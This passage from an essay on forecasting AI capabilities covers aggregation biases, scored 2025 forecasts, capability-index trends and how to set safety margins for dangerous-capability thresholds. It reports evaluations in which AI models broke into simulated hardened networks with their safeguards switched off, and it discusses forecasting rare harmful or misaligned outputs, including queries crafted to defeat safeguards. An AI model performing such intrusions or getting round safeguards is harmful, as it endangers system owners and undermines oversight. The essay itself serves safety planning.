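The right value of a depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. If all five people had learned the same fact, 70 percent would already be correct and any extremizing would overshoot. AI forecasters read many of the same announcements and charts, so their evidence probably overlaps a good deal. Extremizing also overcorrects if the individual forecasters are already overconfident.

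For unlikely events, the formula can move a forecast the wrong way. Suppose everyone starts at 10 percent and five people each learn an independent fact that doubles the odds. Each says 18 percent, although the five facts together justify 78 percent. Extremizing with a = 2 lowers the average to 5 percent, because it pushes the forecast away from 50 percent rather than from the starting point of 10 percent.

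Averages of numerical forecasts can shrink in much the same way. Suppose five people start with an estimate of 40 for a benchmark score, with a standard deviation of 10, and each gets an independent clue whose error has the same standard deviation. Each person should move halfway toward their own clue. If the clues average 60, the forecasts average 50. Someone with all five clues should move five sixths of the way toward that average of 60, to about 57.

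### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, an AI Digest survey asked people to forecast what AI would achieve by the end of that year. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of the 421 respondents. Nearly three quarters claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. The respondents were not a cautious group, since half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

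The table gives their median forecasts. The last column shows how many of the 80 percent ranges that respondents supplied contained the result.

| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
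| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% to 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

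(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3 percent after publishing the review, so the share of ranges for that row may refer to the older figure.)

A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts, and Epoch AI found two likely reasons for the 20-point miss. Some respondents argued that the benchmark was hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny. The second mistake is about companies' behaviour and has little to do with how people extend a trend.

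The respondents' forecasts were no more cautious than the statistical forecasts made in February 2025. Their median fell between the low- and high-elicitation forecasts on Cybench and almost matched the high-elicitation forecast on SWE-Bench Verified. On RE-Bench, it was much higher than the statistical forecast and close to the actual result.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate overall, but it shifted after OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through the survey and the best score jumped from 2 percent to about 24. The median was about 30 percent below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10 percent above it afterwards. Epoch AI's reviewer, who had considered 75 percent a reasonable forecast, admits to having given o3 too much weight. This resembles the error Kahneman and Tversky found, in which people take a striking result as a reliable guide.

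Some of the revenue miss came from an outdated starting figure. The survey used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the three companies' true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion.

Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The medians were 60 percent for cybersecurity and 65 percent for model autonomy, both from low to medium, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, from medium to high. Many respondents doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with weapons of these kinds. All three ratings rose. A fourth question, on persuasion, had a median of 40 percent, but OpenAI dropped the category.

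Extremizing these medians would not have helped. With a = 2, they become 69, 78 and 16 percent, and the average squared error rises from 0.26 to 0.29. The error grows more on the question where the median was on the wrong side of 50 percent than it shrinks on the other two combined.

Individual records differ from the median. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and much too low on revenue, at about $17 billion.

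### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that anyone who expected what these leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done well.

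| Forecast | Source of forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath by end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) by end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon of 3 hours by end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| 4% of work tasks AI-assisted by end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
| $90 billion annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
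| $38 billion annualized revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | About $65 billion |

Todd had expected FrontierMath to reach 97 percent only in 2030, and was still more optimistic than most. Todd's forecast that the 80 percent time horizon would reach six hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track. A forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may turn out too high.

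The largest misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one such problem in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Todd attributes the low forecasts partly to uncertainty early in 2025 about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Todd often responded by choosing a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Suppose time horizons double every eight months on the old trend and every four on the new. Over two years, the old trend gives three doublings and the new one gives six, so the halfway forecast is 4.5. That forecast is 2.8 times too low if the fast trend continues and 2.8 times too high if the slow one returns. This is a reasonable hedge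 for someone who considers both equally likely, even though it looks too cautious afterwards.

The other reason is closer to Wagenaar and Sagaria's finding. Todd had not fully appreciated that, under steady exponential progress, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. Todd corrected for both mistakes at the end of 2025, and the forecasts improved afterward.

### Shrinkage or a general underestimate?

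If forecasters pull their predictions toward the middle, those predictions should be too low for measures that rise quickly and too high for those that rise slowly. If they underestimate progress in general, their predictions should be too low for both.

The 2025 survey seems at first to show forecasters pulling their predictions toward the middle, because they underestimated large increases and overestimated small ones. Scores on OSWorld and Cybench rose by 48 and 47 points, and the forecasts were too low by 13 and 20 points, respectively. SWE-Bench Verified rose by only 9 points after o3, and the forecast was 7 points too high. Revenue grew much faster than respondents expected, while public concern, which they expected to more than quadruple, hardly changed.

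But sorting by result would produce this pattern even in ideal forecasts. The fair test for excessive shrinkage is to regress results on forecasts, where a slope above 1 means the forecasts were too close together. For gains on the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the slope is about 2.0 when measured from the levels after o3 and −0.4 when measured from the levels before it. Respondents used both starting points, and four results from one year are too few to choose between the explanations.

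The forecasts Todd scored fit a general underestimate better than a pull toward the middle. Those for mathematics, programming, time horizons and revenue were mostly too low. A pull toward the middle should have made forecasters expect too much effect on GDP and employment by now, but most correctly expected little. However, the low forecasts share a cause, the recent speed-up in progress, so they are not independent evidence of a lasting human bias.

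If forecasters generally tend toward caution, company leaders are an exception. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists failed predictions by three of them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90 percent of code by 2025, Elon Musk of xAI expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so leaders are probably wrong less often than its list suggests. Leaders may forecast faster progress because they see unreleased models before anyone else, or because they benefit when investors expect rapid progress.

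Forecasts of the same benchmark also vary greatly by forecaster. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent by the end of 2025. Todd's forecast of 32 percent came months later and was for a date a year further away.

Earlier records are mixed. Piper and a co-author concluded that machine-learning researchers and superforecasters were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked predictions that 352 AI researchers made for 32 milestones about six years before ChatGPT's success, and judged them about right overall.

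Cotra's forecasts for 2026 have so far underestimated AI progress, unlike the benchmark forecasts for 2025, which overestimated it. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest 50 percent time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, which already looked too low by early March. In August, Cotra scored ten other predictions in Planned Obsolescence (2026) and found that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than expected. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of the predictions, and progress in video and logistics was roughly on track, though no AI was close to organizing a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra warns that most of the predictions involved tasks that are easy to specify, which also tend to be easier for AI. In January, several people whose views Cotra respects had called these ten predictions somewhat too optimistic.

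## How do these biases affect forecasts of dangerous-capability thresholds?

Shrinkage alone does not make the forecast date of a threshold too late, but thresholds are harder to forecast than ordinary trends. The first model to cross one is usually ahead of the average, and models score zero on tests of some dangerous capabilities until shortly before those capabilities appear. Late warnings also tend to do more harm than early ones, which is a reason to prepare before the expected date even when the forecast is unbiased.

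### Which rules call for a forecast?

Companies set their capability thresholds in published safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that can help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

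Neither definition specifies a score, so a forecaster has to choose a measurable stand-in, such as a capability index, and judge which score corresponds to the threshold. If the index rises by 15 points a year, placing the threshold 5 points too high makes the forecast four months too late, even if the trend line is accurate.

Most rules require developers to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, not to forecast when one will. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but doesn't require them to predict dates. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, does include forecasts. Developers that sign its safety chapter must define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds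 the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for an informal forecast of whether further training would improve a model's results before the next round of tests.

A limit on pretraining loss would be much easier to forecast. Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for laboratories to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Marin's record suggests that a laboratory could predict the loss of a planned run to within a fraction of a percent. But pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write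 code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ a good deal in how dangerous they are.

### The first model to cross

If a threshold applies to every developer, the date that matters is when the first of them reaches it. Suppose the average developer gains 15 index points a year, and five comparable developers differ in true capability by a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of five normally distributed values is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so

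leader's advantage = 1.16 × 3 ≈ 3.5 points

time gained = 3.5 / 15 ≈ 0.23 years.

The leader crosses the threshold nearly three months before the average line does. With ten developers, its lead is 4.6 points, or almost four months. This lead reflects a difference in capability, unlike the top scorer's luck, which raises only the measured score.

The second-best of the five developers is on average only 2 points behind the leader and crosses the threshold about seven weeks later. Hacking ability spread between companies in this way in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks on a company network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second to complete such a simulation. Safeguards at the leading company alone may therefore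 provide little extra time.

A trend line fitted only to frontier models already includes most of the leader's advantage. Epoch AI fitted its trend of 15.5 points a year to models that had set a new record, so adding the leader's 3.5-point advantage to that line would count it twice. The line leaves out only changes in that advantage, such as the extra 1.1 points expected if the number of comparable developers grew from five to ten.

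Index scores are often too imprecise to show which developer leads. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 in November 2025, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. That range is about twice as wide as the 3.5-point lead in the example. A developer with an average overall score may also be well ahead in hacking or biology, and would then cross the threshold in that field before the date forecast from the general index.

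A trend plotted against release date also leaves out internal use. If companies use their models for two months before releasing them, the trend line will show each threshold being crossed two months later than it was.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The company tracks its models with a version of the Epoch index that also uses Anthropic's internal benchmarks, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. On the chart in Anthropic's system card, the report that accompanies a new model, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161, an eight-point gain that had previously taken about six months.

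Anthropic estimated the speed-up by fitting one line before a chosen breakpoint and another after it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or by a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or by a factor of 4.28.

The later break leaves hardly any data after it. If each score has a standard error of 1.2 points, as Epoch AI's ranges suggest for leading models, a slope drawn between two models has a standard error of about 10 points a year if they are two months apart, and about 5 if they are four and a half months apart. Choosing the break because the next model looked impressive also makes the new slope too steep on average, since any luck in that model's score raises the slope.

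The table shows how much the choice matters for a threshold 20 points above Mythos Preview's score. The first two rows use the slope of 13.6 points a year that Anthropic fitted to its leading models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the fitted line.

| Assumption | Points per year | Time from Mythos Preview to threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Progress returns to the old line | 13.6 | 23 months |
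| Old pace continues from the new level | 13.6 | 18 months |
| Trend breaks at Opus 4.5 | 28.8 | 8 months |
| Trend breaks at Opus 4.6 | 67.4 | 4 months |

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which scored only 1.0 point above the old line. Measurement error is a poor explanation for a gap almost five times the error's likely size, even though an extreme result followed by an ordinary one looks like regression to the mean.

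Model size better explains why Mythos Preview jumped ahead and Opus 4.7 did not. Mythos Preview is larger than the Opus models, so the jump could be a single step up to a new size, and Opus 4.7 shows only that the smaller models stayed on their earlier trend. Opus 4.7 did not set a record, so it left Anthropic's estimates of the frontier's slope unchanged. It is also weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up Anthropic's research, because Mythos Preview would have arrived too late to help much with Opus 4.7.

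Later models made a lasting change look more likely. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos with no change in pace, but Anthropic's unreleased models do not fit that explanation. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR's main analysis found scores on Anthropic's index rising 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty, most of which fitted about equally well, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

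A jump and a faster trend can both be real. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a step at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay thinks they are versions of the same underlying model. If so, the chart has fewer independent results than points.

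The LessWrong user nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models drove the 2024 acceleration in the overall frontier, and Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. Each company's progress sped up once, by about a factor of two, so Anthropic's speed-up could be the gain from large-scale reasoning training arriving a year late. If so, the new pace may hold steady. If AI's help with research caused the speed-up, which METR thinks is mostly true by October 2026, better models could make progress faster still. Both explanations fit the past scores, but they give very different dates for a distant threshold.

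Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several candidate curves to each of four capability measures and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fit, rather than choosing a breakpoint by eye. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributes to reasoning models.

### A threshold defined by a slope

All of this uncertainty applies to Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research, which depends on whether progress has doubled in speed. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

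No available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2. If METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is a 95 percent range, and the errors are roughly normal on a log scale, the chance that the index's pace had really doubled was about 40 percent. Reporting that probability would have told readers more than reporting whether the best estimate was above or below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

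### When current scores are zero

For some thresholds, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into the network, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

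AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models some extra access at the start, so the test does not show what a member of the public could do with them. It is still a clear case of a forecast that was too low, because a trend line through the results of GPT-5.6 Sol and any weaker model would have been flat at zero.

A score of zero is less informative than it seems, because ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26 percent. If an attack has many steps, say 20, and the model must get every one right without retrying, the attack can also go from nearly impossible to nearly certain while the underlying skill improves steadily.

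| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A forecaster who measured the individual steps would anticipate the change. Real attackers can retry, which makes the whole attack easier than the table indicates, but partial results are still the best data for estimating a trend.

The security company Irregular gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra graded tests made up of hacking problems, including attacks on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14 percent with Sol to 63 percent with Astra on easy challenges, and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. On a separate test of complete attack scenarios, the average rose from 27 to 59 percent. Sol was therefore already succeeding at a fair number of realistic attacks while it scored zero on AISI's network.

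Graded tests also give little information about levels where models solve nothing, and neither model solved any of Irregular's "Elite" challenges. The trend from the easier levels can't safely be extended to that one, because the labels don't reliably show how difficult a challenge is for an AI. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation works well for the rate of progress on tasks AI can already do with some competence, but badly for tasks it can barely do or cannot do at all. Erdil points to a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which did not mention programming, mathematics, question answering or image generation. Anyone who extrapolated from the listed abilities would have missed most of what mattered by 2025.

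For tasks that are still out of reach, Erdil recommends reasoning from how much computation the human brain uses. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, which adds up to about 10²⁴ by age 30. AI developers can already match both figures, but they lack an equally efficient learning algorithm. Erdil assumes that finding one would take between 10³⁰ operations, perhaps the total used on AI so far, and 10⁴⁵, an upper limit for evolution's search. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely to be enough, the chance of finding the algorithm by 2030 is 20 percent, because a thousandfold increase in computation would cover 3 of the 15. Erdil halves this to 10 percent to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

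The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely. It also gives a date for human-level AI in general rather than for any particular threshold. It is mainly useful for showing that a flat line at zero doesn't justify a near-zero probability. Forecasts based on scores near zero are not always too low, however. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that some of their largest errors were overestimates made when small models scored close to zero.

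### Forecasting the rarest behaviour directly

Ordinary regression describes average results, while a developer may be worried about the single worst response among billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, model those extremes directly. For each test query they estimate the probability *p* that the model produces a harmful behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. This probability can be far too small for the behaviour to appear in testing. They convert it to a score,

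s = −log(−log p),

and look only at the queries with the highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, implies that for many distributions the upper tail is close to a straight line:

log(share of queries that score above s) = a − ks.

They fit *a* and *k* to the highest test scores, then extend the line to estimate the score that only one query in a million, say, would exceed. This is roughly the score to expect from the worst of a million queries.

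Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the behaviour, and *k* is 10. Every thousandfold increase in queries then halves the exponent. The worst of a million queries has about a 3 in 100,000 chance, and the worst of a billion has about a 1 in 180 chance. A test that counted harmful answers to the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found none.

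Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, and 86 percent of their forecasts for misaligned actions were within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts are imprecise, but the risk can range over many orders of magnitude, and an average over the 900 queries would have given almost no information about it.

The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did, which is false if someone deliberately searches for a query that defeats the safeguards. The method also forecasts what one existing model will do over many more queries, not when a future model will become dangerous. But a probability of one in a billion is still a measurement, so repeating the exercise on successive models could reveal a trend while the models still score zero on every pass-or-fail test.

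### A date, a probability or a warning level

Suppose a forecaster expects a threshold to be crossed in 24 months, with a standard deviation of 6 months. The chance of a crossing within the first year is then 2 percent. With a standard deviation of 12 months, it would be 16 percent. A forecast that gives only the central date is easy to understand, but it would be the same in both cases.

Probabilities for a series of dates keep this information. Here they would be 2 percent by month 12, 16 percent by month 18, 50 percent by month 24 and 84 percent by month 30. They can also reflect uncertainty about which curve to use. If an exponential and a quadratic seem equally plausible, the forecaster can average the probabilities from both, because choosing one would make the range too narrow.

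The third option is to fix a capability level instead of a date, and begin preparing when a model reaches it. The warning level has to be below the threshold by at least

growth rate × preparation time + allowance for error.

Suppose the threshold is 180 on the index, growth is 15 points a year and safeguards take six months to prepare. The index would rise 7.5 points during that preparation. If individual models scatter around the trend by 3 points and the measurement error is 1.2 points, an allowance that covers 90 percent of cases adds 4.1 points. Subtracting both amounts from 180 gives a warning level of about 168.

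This approach needs no forecast of when the trend will reach 180, but it does depend on the growth rate. If that rate doubles, the same 7.5 points leave three months to prepare instead of six. A single large step could also use up the whole preparation allowance. Mythos Preview, for example, scored about 8 points above Opus 4.6. Testing models during training, before anyone uses them, makes the steps between tests smaller.

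Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set its safety margin in effective compute, which counts improvements in algorithms as if they were extra computation. The policy aimed for tests that would trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, this margin gives about eight months of warning. The EU code also calls for a safety margin, which should allow for later improvements in capability, tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, and the historical accuracy of similar assessments.

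A company can also build a margin into the burden of proof. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking. OODA Loop reported that OpenAI later concluded the model did meet the threshold. If a company applies stronger safeguards as soon as it cannot rule out a capability, it protects people earlier than if it waits for proof.

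### Why an unbiased forecast still needs a margin

Preparing too early wastes money and delays useful products. Preparing too late leaves a dangerous capability without safeguards. Suppose each month of lateness costs nine times as much as each month of earliness. Postponing the safeguards by one more day saves a little if the threshold has not yet been crossed and costs nine times as much if it has. The best date is where these balance:

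chance of already having crossed = 1 / (1 + 9) = 10 percent.

In the example, the best date is month 16.3, almost eight months before the central forecast of month 24. That forecast is right on average, so the margin comes entirely from the uncertainty and from being late doing more harm than being early. If the two were equally harmful, the best date would be month 24, and if being late were 99 times as harmful, it would be month 10.

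Suppose the forecaster also worries that regression to the mean hides danger, and tries to correct for it with reverse regression. If R² is 0.84 and the data are centred two years in the past, this moves the forecast 7.7 months earlier, which happens to equal the margin. The table gives the expected loss for each plan, counting each month of earliness as one unit.

| Plan | Safeguards ready | Chance of being late | Expected cost |
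|---|---|---|---|
| Central date | Month 24 | 50% | 23.9 |
| Margin only | Month 16.3 | 10% | 10.5 |
| Margin and "correction" | Month 8.6 | 0.5% | 15.5 |

The margin reduces the expected loss by more than half, but the correction then reverses over a third of that reduction. Both changes address the same concern about an unexpectedly high result, so the forecaster has counted it twice. Using both would be right only if being late were about 190 times as bad as being early.

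Some people think a catastrophe would be 190 times as bad as a delay. They should argue for that ratio openly, so that others can dispute it. The size of the shrinkage correction depends on the choice of data, not on the harm at stake.

Forecasters should correct real biases before adding a margin. The central date is wrong if, for example, noisy compute estimates have flattened the trend or the forecaster has fitted a straight line despite a recent acceleration. The correction moves the centre of the forecast and the margin covers the spread that remains, so doing both is not double counting. Uncertainty about the size of the bias widens that spread, so the margin should be larger.
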